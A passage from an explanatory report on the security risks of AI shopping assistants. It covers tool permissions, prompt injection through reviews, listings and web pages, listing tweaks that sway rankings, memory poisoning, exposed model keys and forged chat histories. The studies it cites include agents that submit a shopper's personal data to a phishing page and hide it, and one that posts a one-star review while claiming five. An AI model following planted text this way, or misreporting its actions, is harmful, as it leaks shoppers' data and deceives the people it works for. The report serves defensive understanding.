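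Amazon's assistant can also add items to the cart on a schedule. A shopper might ask for pet food every month, or for sunscreen if it drops to $10 and the shopper has not bought any for two months. The shopper then reviews the cart and pays. Volvoikar compares this with Subscribe & Save, Amazon's subscription service, which ships products automatically. The scheduled cart takes an extra step, but it avoids deliveries of things the household no longer needs. If a misled assistant set up a monthly schedule for an unwanted item, the item would reappear in the cart every month until the shopper deleted the schedule.

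Mistakes in a gift registry can cost someone else money. If the assistant adds a $200 blender to a couple's wedding registry by mistake, a guest who sees it has no reason to doubt that the couple wants it. The couple can easily remove it, but they have to notice it before a guest buys it.

Some write tools are almost harmless. Sparky can make a shelf label flash in a Walmart store to help a shopper find a product. If a misled assistant flashed the wrong label, the shopper would lose a minute or so.

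### Changing orders, subscriptions and deliveries

Many of the 100-plus tasks Amazon's assistant can handle concern purchases customers have already made. For example, it can pause a subscription or change where the driver leaves a parcel. Sood (2026), in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*, points out that these tasks aren't complicated, but that finding the right setting in Amazon's app can be a hassle.

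A misled assistant could pause a baby formula subscription or tell the driver to leave an expensive parcel by the road. The shopper can restart the subscription at no cost, but may not notice the pause until the formula runs out. Cancelling an order can also do lasting harm if the item sells out or its price rises before the shopper orders it again.

Address changes become harder to reverse as the order moves through the warehouse. OneStock's tool works only while the items in the order remain editable. This protects parcels that have already left, but a shopper who discovers a false address too late cannot use the tool to correct it. A change made just before the deadline leaves the shopper the least time to do so.

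Changing the customer's saved address would be worse, because every later order might go to the wrong place. Tau-bench includes a tool for changing it. Amazon's published examples mention delivery instructions, but not changes to the default address.

Flipkart's assistant, Flippi, avoids these risks because it leaves order problems to customer support. Rajasekar and colleagues describe how it guides customers to their order history, where they can open a help request about a particular purchase. If Flippi were misled, it could send someone to the wrong help page but could not redirect a parcel. But customers have to leave the conversation and may have to explain the problem again.

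### Refunds, discounts and promises

Refund tools can spare customers a long wait for a small refund. They also attract people who want to cheat the retailer, and the shopper using the assistant may be one of them. The earlier tools on the list mostly put the shopper at risk, but the retailer usually pays for refund fraud.

The possible loss from a misled assistant depends on what its tools let the model decide. Zorem's *What the AI Can Do (Tools)* documents a returns assistant for shops that run on WooCommerce software. It can list a customer's returnable orders and file a return request, which must pass the same policy checks as the shop's ordinary form. A misled assistant could request an unwanted return, but the customer could simply keep the product. Karta's *Tools* lists the tools of a simulated shop, including one that issues gift cards. If a real shop let its model choose the amount,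 one bad conversation could cost it a lot of money. The shop could block the card when it found the mistake, but it would not recover any balance the customer had already spent.

An assistant can cost a company money even without a refund tool. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

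In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot said, and held the company responsible for everything on the site, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. The chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of the website against another.

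The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and it does not require a company to honour everything someone tricks its chatbot into saying. Moffatt had to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer, which would be much harder for a customer who had manipulated the chatbot. But an honest customer who reads "your refund is approved" may have a claim even if the assistant never called a refund tool. Retailers therefore need to check what the assistant promises as well as which tools it uses.

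### Buying without a final review

Amazon's automatic purchase lets a shopper approve an order long before the assistant places it. A Prime member might ask the assistant to buy a pair of headphones when they are 30% off. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, written when the assistant was still called Rufus, the app then shows the price alert for review, and the member ticks a box to turn on automatic buying and taps to create the alert. The assistant checks the price every 30 minutes for up to six months.

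The feature has limits besides the free 24-hour cancellation. It only covers items that Amazon ships from its own warehouses, as Volvoikar notes. According to *Amazon Auto Buy feature*, a post on the bargain forum Slickdeals, each request buys one unit and an account can have up to 200 active requests. Even with these limits, 200 requests for $30 items could add up to $6,000.

Amazon ships these orders to the customer's default address, which also limits theft. If the buying tool doesn't accept an address, a misled model can order the wrong product but can't send it to a stranger. That protection disappears if another tool lets the assistant change the default address.

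Amazon says customers save an average of 20% on each automatic purchase. Shoppers could get much of that saving from an ordinary price alert, which tells them about the discount and leaves the purchase to them. Automatic buying helps most when the shopper would miss the alert or the product sells out within minutes. But a shopper may forget they asked the assistant to buy headphones, buy a pair elsewhere and receive a second pair four months later.

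In a 2025 YouGov survey cited by Digital Commerce 360, only 4% of respondents were willing to let an AI assistant buy something they had not checked themselves. Amazon's feature requires less trust because the shopper has already chosen the product and the price. Alexa+ also accepts a spoken "buy it now", which leaves more room for error if the shopper does not check on a screen which product it found.

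With Buy for Me, Amazon's assistant can also shop at other companies' stores. When it finds an eligible product that Amazon does not sell, the shopper can tap a button to have Amazon order it on the other merchant's site. Amazon uses the shopper's primary address and credit card, so the shopper does not have to create another account or type in a card number.

A mistake with Buy for Me may be harder to fix than one in Amazon's own store, because the shopper also depends on the other merchant's rules for cancellations and returns. The merchant also receives the delivery address so it can send the product, and cancelling the order does not erase the address from the merchant's records.

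### Running code

Some general AI assistants can write and run short programs. In a retail app, this could help a customer work out how much paint an oddly shaped room needs, or compare forty detergents by price per wash.

Letting an assistant run code is risky because the code can do more than the retailer intended. A cart tool can only change a cart, but a program can potentially read files, use stored passwords or contact other systems, depending on the machine that runs it. If the retailer has not isolated that machine, one misled assistant could expose the data of customers who have never used it. The retailer could restore deleted records from a backup, but could not take back data that someone had copied.

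Most shopping questions do not require a general code tool. ShoppingBench has a tool that only calculates discounts and budgets, and tau-bench has a simple calculator. Zorem's assistant cannot run arbitrary commands, according to its documentation. None of the features that Amazon and Walmart advertise to shoppers clearly needs a general code tool. If a retailer leaves it out, the assistant cannot do some unusual calculations, but the retailer avoids the failure on the list that is hardest to contain.

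### A hypothetical comparison of losses

As an invented example, suppose that hostile text misleads an assistant in 100 shopping sessions, and each time the assistant chooses an unwanted $30 item. Without the shopper's review, these choices could lead to $3,000 in unwanted purchases.

If the assistant can only add items to the cart, shoppers can remove any they don't want before paying. Suppose it adds an unwanted $30 item to 100 shoppers' carts and 10 of them miss it. Those 10 lose a total of $300. If the assistant can buy the item without the shopper reviewing the order, all 100 pay for it and lose a total of $3,000 before cancellations.

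If half the shoppers cancel in time, the loss is still $1,500. Automatic buying would be as safe as the cart only if 90% of shoppers cancelled in time. That seems unlikely, because every shopper who uses the cart has to go through checkout, while many people ignore notifications for a day. Returns would reduce the loss further, but someone would have to pay for return shipping.

Shoppers also spend time reviewing the cart when nothing is wrong. If the 100 misled sessions occur among 100,000 sessions and each review takes 15 seconds, shoppers spend about 417 hours to prevent $2,700 in losses, or roughly $6.50 per hour. If the same 100 occur among only 10,000 sessions, the figure is about $65 per hour. A retailer that expects few attacks could reasonably decide not to require a review for cheap, familiar items. But this calculation leaves out ordinary mistakes, which a review can also catch.

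Now suppose the assistant has a tool that reads the shopper's address, and hostile text makes it send the address to an outside server. After 100 misled sessions, whoever runs the server has 100 addresses. The shoppers see no unexpected item in the cart and receive no order notification, so they have nothing to review. Even if they all discover the leak within an hour, their addresses have already been exposed.

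If the tool returned each shopper's whole address book, the total would rise to 300 addresses at three per account, and some would belong to relatives who have never used the assistant. The retailer can't sensibly put a price on these addresses, because most people would suffer little harm, while someone hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger. It has to prevent the leak, for example by giving the model only the label "Home" and a delivery date. The assistant could still answer most questions about a parcel, but the shopper would have to open the order page to check the street and house number.

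## How reviews, listings and web pages can give the assistant instructions

An attacker may be able to make an assistant leak an address or recommend a bad product by writing text, such as a review, a listing or a web page, that the language model will read while answering an ordinary question. This doesn't require breaking into the retailer's systems.

Planted text that contains instructions for the model is a prompt injection. Planted text can also mislead the model with claims alone, whether true or false. These claims are harder to police because they look like ordinary advertising.

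### Why a model can treat a review as an instruction

Web developers solved a similar problem, called SQL injection, years ago. Many shops keep their catalogue in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Early websites often inserted customers' text directly into these commands, so an attacker could type a fragment of SQL into the search box and the database would run it, sometimes exposing or changing everything it held.

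Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's words to the database separately. The database then searches for those words and never runs them, even if they are SQL.

Language models have no equivalent fix, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model reads everything as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), with no separate channel for commands. All of these tokens influence which token the model predicts next.

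Developers can mark where a review begins and ends, and can train the model to give the retailer's instructions priority. Both measures make attacks fail more often. But the model learns this priority from examples as a tendency, and some text will still override it. Blocking known phrases doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can reword the instruction. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

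The article compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Someone who writes a review can't look up a stranger's orders, but an assistant that reads the review may be able to. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain control of every tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary software.

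SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected. David C fears that prompt injection attacks will also peak years after the technique was discovered, because companies are now adding language models to most of their software.

### Who can write what the assistant reads

Most shops let customers with an ordinary account review products. Some accept reviews only from buyers, so an attacker has to buy the product first. Shops also filter reviews for profanity and fake praise. SureBright's *Agent Hijacking 101* (2026), a blog post from an e-commerce company, argues that these filters would miss a sentence addressed to software. The post gives no data, but the claim is plausible for filters built before the assistants.

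A model could in principle flag a review as suspicious when its text contradicts its star rating. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, gave shopping agents the same hostile review with a matching rating and with an opposite one. Agents running on GPT-5 carried out the attack in 56% of runs when the rating matched and 19% when it did not. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 86% in both cases. Even the lower rate with GPT-5 offers little protection, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating.

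Sellers' listings often arrive through automatic feeds that nobody reads line by line. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the listing rules of 15 platforms. All 15 require sellers to describe their own products truthfully, but none forbids text designed to manipulate an AI agent. The closest rules target hidden text and keyword stuffing, so they don't cover a visible, true statement written to manipulate an agent. Davidson and colleagues recommend an explicit ban but expect that platforms could afford only spot checks to enforce it.

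Customers and sellers can also answer questions on product pages. SureBright says shops often leave these answers unmoderated, but again gives no figures. A planted answer might be especially persuasive because it looks like a reply to what the shopper asked. The main shopping experiments planted their text elsewhere, so they don't show how well this would work.

Sellers upload product photos, and many shops let customers add their own to reviews. Models that accept images can read words in them that a text filter will miss. *Who Pays the Price?* reports a small test with three packs of Diet Pepsi. The researchers added false promotional claims to the picture of the 15-pack, which the agent had chosen least often, without changing the page's text. The agent then chose the 15-pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for that pack, the agent still chose it 23%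 of the time.

A retailer can't moderate other people's web pages, so it can only decide which pages the assistant may fetch and what the assistant may do after reading them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* explains that page authors can hide text from human visitors, for instance by shrinking it to a single pixel or making it nearly transparent. Software that extracts the page's words may still pass the hidden text to the model. Limiting the assistant to selected sites does not fully protect it, because some trusted publications print readers' comments alongside their articles.

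### Getting a product recommended

An attacker can influence recommendations even if the assistant has no tool beyond search. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a program that only condenses reviews, as Flippi's summaries do. A planted review could still make the program praise one toaster or criticise the others.

In an early experiment that became well known in the retail trade, Harvard researchers added text to the description of an invented coffee machine, the ColdBrew Master, and a language model then consistently recommended it (*Retail's Next Tech Breach Won't Be a Hack*, The Robin Report). A program had tuned the added text using the model's internal weights, which few sellers could do with a retailer's model.

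Sellers now have easier methods. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of altering a listing, including the Harvard method. A language model ranked lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, before and after the change. The researchers tested 729 items and shuffled each list ten times because models tend to favour certain positions. They scored each method by the number of places an item gained, divided by the number of places between first and last. An item that rose from eighth to fifth in a list of ten would score 3/9, or 0.33.

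The Harvard method scored only 0.01 and moved none of its 30 test products into first place. Like a real seller, it had no access to the exact instructions given to the ranking model. The best method scored 0.18, a gain of about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of items into first place. It used one model to suggest additions to a listing and kept those that raised the listing's position. A seller could do something similar by repeatedly asking a shop's public assistant for recommendations and editing the listing in response.

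Such testing may not be necessary. When Nimase and colleagues simply had a model rewrite each listing in several persuasive styles at once, 22% of items moved into first place. All these figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model. GPT-4o mini was less easily influenced, and no method scored above 0.10 on it.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They collected Amazon search results for 15 product categories, with 200 products in each, and tried to promote the last item in each list of ten. They added text that resembled either a buyer's review or a reasoned comparison, and revised it until the model's ranking was close to the one they wanted. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, the most effective kind of text moved the last item to first place in 80.3%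 of trials.

The gap between 24% and 80% may come partly from how the two teams measured success. Jin and colleagues report their best strategy and start from a fixed order, while Nimase and colleagues use the middle result from ten shuffled orders. When Nimase and colleagues scored the same altered listings twice, first with the software its inventors had released and then with their own, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.05. Retailers would therefore learn more from testing their own ranking step than from either the 24% or the 80% figure.

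Davidson and colleagues show that a seller can sway newer models without putting any instructions in the text. In their scenario, a seller publishes web pages that link an invented substance to illness, and truthfully states that a product does not contain it. An assistant that looks up the substance may then favour the only product advertised as free of it. The bad recommendation results from caution about health, which retailers want in an assistant.

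One study tested eight models on beauty products, food supplements, job adverts and rental listings, with 250 trials per model and category. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories when a false claim appeared in a search result. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly were not, and some ranked the product no higher, or lower, than they did without the claim. Most models gave the claim more weight when it appeared in the user's own message, which suggests that training them to trust search results less helps. The researchers supplied the search results themselves, so they did not test whether a real search engine would return pages containing the false claim.

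Telling the assistant to ignore unfamiliar substances would penalise honest sellers of new ingredients or fabrics. When asked directly, most models recognised the invented names as fake, although they rarely mentioned this while ranking products. But they were poor at distinguishing the invented names from genuine terms that had appeared since February 2026, scoring between 0.56 and 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

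Planted claims can also make a shopper pay more. *AgentLAB* (2026) put persuasive text in search results and on product pages, and shopping agents then chose products that cost two to three times as much. In one example, the agent spent $49.99 on sportswear even though it had seen a similar item for $13.71. Without the planted text, agents usually found something close to the lowest price.

Retailers can screen listings before the assistant reads them, but effective manipulation often resembles normal sales copy. *SCI-Defense* (2026) points out that attackers prefer fluent text because shoppers read the same listing. Nimase and colleagues tried a second language model as a screener. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6% of unaltered listings, it caught only 31% of the rewrites that combined several persuasive styles. A list of banned promotional words caught 74% of these combined-style rewrites,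 but only 19% of rewrites that added statistics. In a catalogue of a million honest listings, a 6% error rate would mean 60,000 false alarms, so a retailer might prefer to move a suspicious listing lower in the results rather than remove it.

### Triggering an action or revealing data

An attacker can use the assistant to change an account only if it has a write tool, and to extract private details only if it has a way to send data out. Several experiments have given agents both capabilities.

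In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala describes a test by the security company F-Secure. Kankaala built a mock multi-seller marketplace and a shopping agent that ran on Claude Haiku. The agent's memory held a fictional shopper's name, address, card details, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. The agent had to find a well-reviewed spring coat at a good price and buy it. One review mentioned a discount code on another website, a phishing page built to collect personal details.

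In 12 of 100 runs, the agent opened the page and submitted the shopper's name, date of birth and Social Security digits. It almost never told the shopper it had done this, and usually wrote in its final message only that the discount code had not worked or that it could not find one. In the other 88 runs, it ignored the offer or made up a code.

With 100 runs, the true rate for this setup could plausibly be between about 7% and 20%. Kankaala also deliberately made the agent easy to mislead, using vague instructions and a cheap model, because companies might do the same to save money. A better model and stricter instructions would probably lower the rate. But even a low rate can matter on a large site. If a review misled the assistant in one conversation out of 1,000, and the assistant read it in 50,000 conversations before the retailer removed it, about 50 shoppers would be affected.

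Two further studies used the shop in WebArena, a set of test websites for AI agents. The shop runs on Magento 2, open-source software that many real shops also use. In the first study, *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers posted a hostile review from an ordinary customer account. They then asked an agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who praised its resistance to fingerprints. After reading the hostile review, the agent went to a web address the researchers had chosen. *AgentVigil* reports that the same method could send the agent to phishing sites or make it download malicious files or send out private information.

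The paper gives no success rate for this demonstration. The researchers had refined their attacks on a separate set of shopping and browsing tasks, using a program that repeatedly varied the wording, with the success or failure of each attempt as its only feedback. On an agent running GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 36% with handwritten attacks to 70% with refined ones. Some models responded differently. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the handwritten attacks succeeded more often than the refined ones.

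*Who Pays the Price?* reports success rates, which the demonstration does not. It tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, on the Magento shop, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planted text appeared only where a real customer or seller could write, in reviews, ratings and product details. The attackers' goals included unwanted purchases, altered or cancelled orders and the disclosure of personal information. In 1,872 runs with planted text, the attack succeeded 42% to 69% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

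| Agent | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| BrowserUse | 53.0% | 53.9% |

Changing the model made a large difference to NanoBrowser and almost none to BrowserUse, so a retailer can't judge an assistant's safety from the model alone. Both models are well over a year old, and current ones may resist injected instructions better.

Attacks that harmed the shopper succeeded in about half of the runs but seriously disrupted the shopper's own task in only about 19%. The shopper would often have received what they asked for and had no obvious reason to check further.

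Planted text worked best when it fitted the shopper's request. When the attacker promoted a product from the category the shopper wanted, the attack succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs, compared with 28% to 31% for a product from a different category. Kankaala saw the same pattern in an agent that seemed to ignore crude commands but sometimes followed an offer of a discount. A model can't just ignore every suggestion in a review, because shoppers ask it to read reviews for suggestions.

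Attackers can also use the assistant to harm a seller. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public hacking competition, describes a shopper who asked an assistant to post a five-star review. Planted text disguised as a policy update made the assistant post a one-star review and tell the shopper it had posted the five-star one. In another example, text on a product page urged the agent to buy a three-pack of coffee, but the agent ignored it and followed the shopper's request for a single pack.

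### Which results apply to a retailer's own assistant

None of these experiments tested a shopping assistant that a retailer had released. The three tests with planted reviews used agents that a shopper would run, which browse a shop from outside, as a person does. The ranking studies come closer to a retailer's own system.

| Experiment | Who would run the agent | What carries over to a retailer's assistant |
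|---|---|---|
| Kankaala | The shopper | A review can extract personal data if the assistant can send data to outside sites |
| *AgentVigil* | The shopper | An ordinary customer account is enough to reach the model |
| *Who Pays the Price?* | The shopper | Text that fits the shopper's task works best |
| Nimase and colleagues | The retailer, for ranking only | Sellers can gain places with fluent rewriting |
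| Jin and colleagues | A general search assistant | The order of results and added text both affect the ranking |
| Davidson and colleagues | Either | False claims on the web can affect a ranking if the assistant searches there |

Summaries of this research sometimes don't distinguish between a store's agent and a shopper's. SureBright describes a 2026 study in which a review hijacked "the store's shopping agent" on a Magento 2 site. The details match the demonstration in *AgentVigil*, but that paper is from 2025 and its agent worked for the shopper.

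A browser agent can open any address and fill in any form, but a retailer's assistant can do only what its tools allow. The F-Secure attack would therefore fail against an assistant that can't contact outside sites. The retailer can also inspect reviews before the model receives them and remove a hostile one for every shopper at once.

In other respects, a retailer's assistant is more exposed than a browser agent. It usually starts with access to the shopper's account, whereas a browser agent has to log in. It also finds reviews more reliably. In one test with BrowserUse, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs when the agent started from the shop's homepage and in 97% when it started at the planted text. The difference was attributed to agents that failed before they reached the text. A retailer's backend delivers reviews directly to the assistant, so such failures would not protect its customers.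 However, the backend delivers only a selection of reviews, and a hostile review has no effect in conversations where the search step leaves it out.

### How planted text can outlast a conversation

Deleting a hostile review stops the assistant from reading it again, but the review may already have altered the assistant's memory. Suppose a shopper asks about running shoes, and a planted review makes the model record that the shopper wants only one brand. Weeks later, the shopper asks for hiking boots. The orchestrator adds the stored preference to the model's input, and the assistant recommends the same brand even though the review has been deleted.

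The false entry may also influence the model more than the review did, because the claim appeared in the review as a stranger's opinion but appears in the memory as a fact about the shopper. If the memory doesn't record where each entry came from, neither the model nor the retailer can easily tell the false entry from a true one.

A planted claim can carry over into later conversations even if the model has no tool for saving memories. Some systems summarise each conversation automatically, and the summary may include the claim. Purchase history can have a similar effect in an assistant that uses it to fill carts, as Sparky does. If a misled assistant puts an unfamiliar brand of coffee in the cart and the shopper buys it without noticing, the assistant may add the same brand again when the shopper later asks for "my usual coffee".

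The best-known evidence that planted instructions can have lasting effects comes from ChatGPT, a general assistant. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that these instructions could stay in ChatGPT's memory and affect later conversations. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) cites his work, including an attack known as SpAIware. The shopping experiments did not test for lasting effects. Kankaala's agent had a persistent memory, but the attack only took data from it.

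A retailer can reduce the risk by saving only what the shopper types, not conclusions the model draws while reading outside text. The assistant would then learn more slowly. A shopper who always picks the fragrance-free option would have to mention the preference before the assistant remembered it.

### How common planted text is

Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of known attacks, used the company's Gemini model to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles that explain prompt injection.

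The genuine cases included pranks, instructions to AI systems to stay away, and attempts to make assistants promote a particular business. Some of the promotional text appeared to come from automated marketing software, which would make it easy to spread. Google found few attempts to steal data, and most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners.

The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The search would also have missed attacks with unfamiliar wording, and the persuasive claims that Nimase and Davidson studied contain no telltale phrases. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block automated copying, so the figures are weak evidence about reviews on large shopping sites.

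Other security companies have found planted text. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports prompt injection that its researchers observed on live web pages. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some of the people planting the text share tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

No retailer appears to have publicly confirmed that planted text misled its shopping assistant. The Robin Report calls prompt injection an emerging risk for retail, and its retail examples are experiments or hypothetical cases.

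The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A manipulated recommendation looks much like an ordinary bad one, and shoppers may never learn of a leak if the assistant doesn't mention it. Retailers could learn more by searching their own reviews, listings and customer answers for planted instructions, as Google did with the web. That would at least show how many people have tried, but no large retailer appears to have published such a count.

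## Weak points in the app and its connection to the retailer's servers

Someone who wants to mislead an assistant can use their own phone to send the retailer's servers messages that the app would never have sent, instead of planting a review and waiting for the model to read it.

Encryption stops a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi from reading an app's traffic, but the phone's owner can install a program that decrypts the messages and changes them on the way. The owner can also skip the app and send messages to the server directly. Developers of online shops therefore follow an old rule that the server must not rely on anything the phone sends. The phone can send the shopper's choice of blender, for example, but the server looks up the price so that customers can't set their own.

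For a shopping assistant, this rule determines where the retailer keeps the keys to its AI services, who stores the conversation, how the server identifies each shopper and how the app displays answers. Most of the evidence comes from general AI apps, chatbots on small websites, and the customer service chatbots of Eurostar, a train operator, and Lenovo, a computer maker. Neither company's chatbot is a shopping assistant in a retail app, but a shopping assistant raises the same problems and usually has access to more.

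### Keys to the language model

A retailer that uses another company's language model pays that company for it. The provider identifies the retailer by a key, a long string of characters sent with every request, and anyone who has the key can make requests at the retailer's expense. If developers put the key in the app, every user has a copy, so it belongs on the backend. The app sends the shopper's message to the backend, which adds the key and forwards the request to the provider.

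In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for exposed credentials in iPhone apps with AI features. In October 2025 they searched the US App Store for the names of models and for phrases such as "AI assistant", which returned 5,619 apps, and drew a random sample of 1,092. Student testers tried each one and kept the 444 that had a working AI feature they could use without paying. The researchers then used each feature while a program recorded the app's traffic. Whenever they found a possible way into an AI service, they repeated the request once with a harmless message. The server answered for 282 of the 444 apps (64%).

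Only 54 of the 282 apps exposed an AI provider's own key.

| What the traffic revealed | Apps | What a stranger could do with it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI provider's key | 54 | Use the provider's models at the developer's expense | Cancel the key and keep its replacement on the backend |
| A backend that asks for no credential | 92 | Use the model through that backend | Require a credential and limit each user's requests |
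| A token for the developer's backend | 136 | Use the model through that backend until the token expires | Give tokens a short life and have the server enforce it |

About half of the apps with exposed keys also revealed the developer's instructions to the model, because an app that contacts the provider directly has to send both. The 136 tokens are less alarming than the keys, because any app with a login gives the phone a token that the phone's owner can always read. The risk depends on what the token allows and how long it stays valid.

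These figures are of little use for judging large retailers, because the search favoured apps built around a chatbot and half of the affected apps had 16 ratings or fewer, though one had more than 2.3 million. A large retailer can keep the key on the backend with almost no loss of usefulness, because the assistant already needs the backend to reach the catalogue and the cart.

Gao and colleagues notified the developers and tested the 282 apps again after 90 days. Developers had fixed 78, and the researchers could no longer reach the servers of another 83. The second test confirmed that only 66 apps, or 23%, were still exploitable, although the paper's summary puts the figure at 72%. Of those 66, 31 had backends that required no credential. A developer can cancel a key in minutes, but adding a login usually means changing both the server and the app.

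Keys are no safer in a model's instructions than in the app. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a travel-planning app whose developer had put a map-service key in the model's instructions and later cancelled the key.

### How harmless Google keys became sensitive

A key can also become dangerous after the app is released. For more than a decade, Google told developers they could put keys for services such as Maps in web pages and apps. These keys only identified the developer's project for billing.

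In February 2026, Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* showed that when developers enabled Gemini on a project, the project's existing keys could use it too unless someone had restricted them. Google gave no warning, and new keys were unrestricted by default. An engineer who tried Gemini for an internal prototype could therefore turn a map key in a three-year-old app into a key for an AI service. Anyone who copied that key could run up charges, use up the project's quota or read files stored with Gemini.

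Leon, who works for Truffle Security, found 2,863 such keys in a November 2025 archive of public web pages. One was on the website of a Google product. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, but reclassified it as a bug a week later.

CloudSEK's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* reports a similar search of the 10,000 most-installed Android apps. The security company found 32 keys in 22 apps and confirmed that each key could access Gemini. Its published table names 21 of the apps, including Taobao. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google API Keys Quietly Gain Access to Gemini on Android Devices* dates the findings to April 2026, a month before Alibaba launched Taobao's assistant. That assistant runs on Qwen, so the Google key was probably unrelated to it.

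One key, from the language-learning app ELSA Speak, gave access to a list of stored audio files that appeared to be users' speech recordings. The file stores behind the other 31 keys were empty. CloudSEK's rate of about one app in 450 is far below the 64% that Gao and colleagues found, because CloudSEK looked for only one type of key in popular apps of all kinds.

Even a key that exposes no files can be expensive. CloudSEK cites an online forum account of a developer who received a budget alert at $40 and cancelled every key within ten minutes, but the bill reached $15,400 because the billing figures were about 30 hours behind. Such delays make an alert a poor substitute for a spending limit. A retailer that keeps its key on the backend can count requests as they arrive and cut off a customer who sends thousands.

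Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google also planned to reject all standard keys by September, in favour of a new type that works only with Gemini by default. Retailers can help prevent keys from gaining unintended access by restricting each one to a single service and keeping AI experiments in a separate project. If a published key has already gained such access, restricting it is less disruptive than cancelling it, which could break the map for customers who haven't updated the app.

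### Who stores the conversation

A language model doesn't remember a conversation by itself, so the orchestrator has to give it the earlier messages, or a summary of them, each time the shopper writes. Some developers store this history on the shopper's device, and the app or web page sends it back with every new message. The shopper can then change what either side said.

An attacker who can rewrite the chat history has more influence over the model than one who can only type into the chat box. Each message the model receives is labeled as coming from the operator, the user, the assistant or a tool, and the model is trained to use these labels to put the operator's instructions first. Anything typed into the chat box is labeled as the user's, but an attacker who rewrites the history can also write messages under the other labels.

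In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that small businesses use to add a chatbot to their website. Eight of the plugins, serving about 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether it had been forged. Seven of those eight also accepted forged operator instructions. Fewer than 8,000 working chatbots were at risk, because only 125 of 200 sites in a spot check had one that answered. About a tenth of all the sites in the study were shops.

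The researchers tried to obtain the operator's instructions from chatbots on 300 websites that used the most popular plugin. Simply asking worked on 1% of the sites, but sending a forged operator message first raised that to 56%.

They also built a sales chatbot for water bottles and tested it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test, they asked it to write computer code unrelated to bottles, at the site owner's expense. In another, they tried to make it send a staff notification to the wrong channel, with a link they had chosen. The table shows how often they succeeded.

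| Attack | Instructions to the chatbot | Ordinary user message | Forged assistant message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Loose | 10% | 59% |
| Writing code | Explicit ban on coding | 0% | 15% |
| Misusing the notification tool | Loose | 37% | 48% |
| Misusing the notification tool | Explicit ban on coding | 37% | 71% |

The ban on coding worked well against requests for code but did nothing to protect the tool. When the researchers added rules about the tool itself, attacks succeeded 40% to 75% less often. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

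A customer could forge an assistant message promising a refund, or a tool result approving a return. The forgery achieves little if the refund tool checks the order records before paying. But the customer might still cite the forged promise in a dispute, as Jake Moffatt did with a genuine answer from Air Canada's chatbot. The retailer can disprove the promise only if it has its own copy of the conversation.

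The simplest fix is to store the conversation on the backend, so that the phone sends only the new message. Kaya and colleagues also suggest digital signatures. The server calculates a code from each message and a secret that never leaves the backend. If someone alters the message, the code no longer matches. With signatures, a retailer does not have to keep a customer's questions about a pregnancy or a funeral, though it may still want a copy of the conversation to investigate complaints and attacks.

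Kaya and colleagues told the plugins' makers about the flaw in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, had moved message handling to its servers. Another maker left the flaw in place, saying that some customers' setups rely on editing messages, but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six plugins had no fix when the paper appeared.

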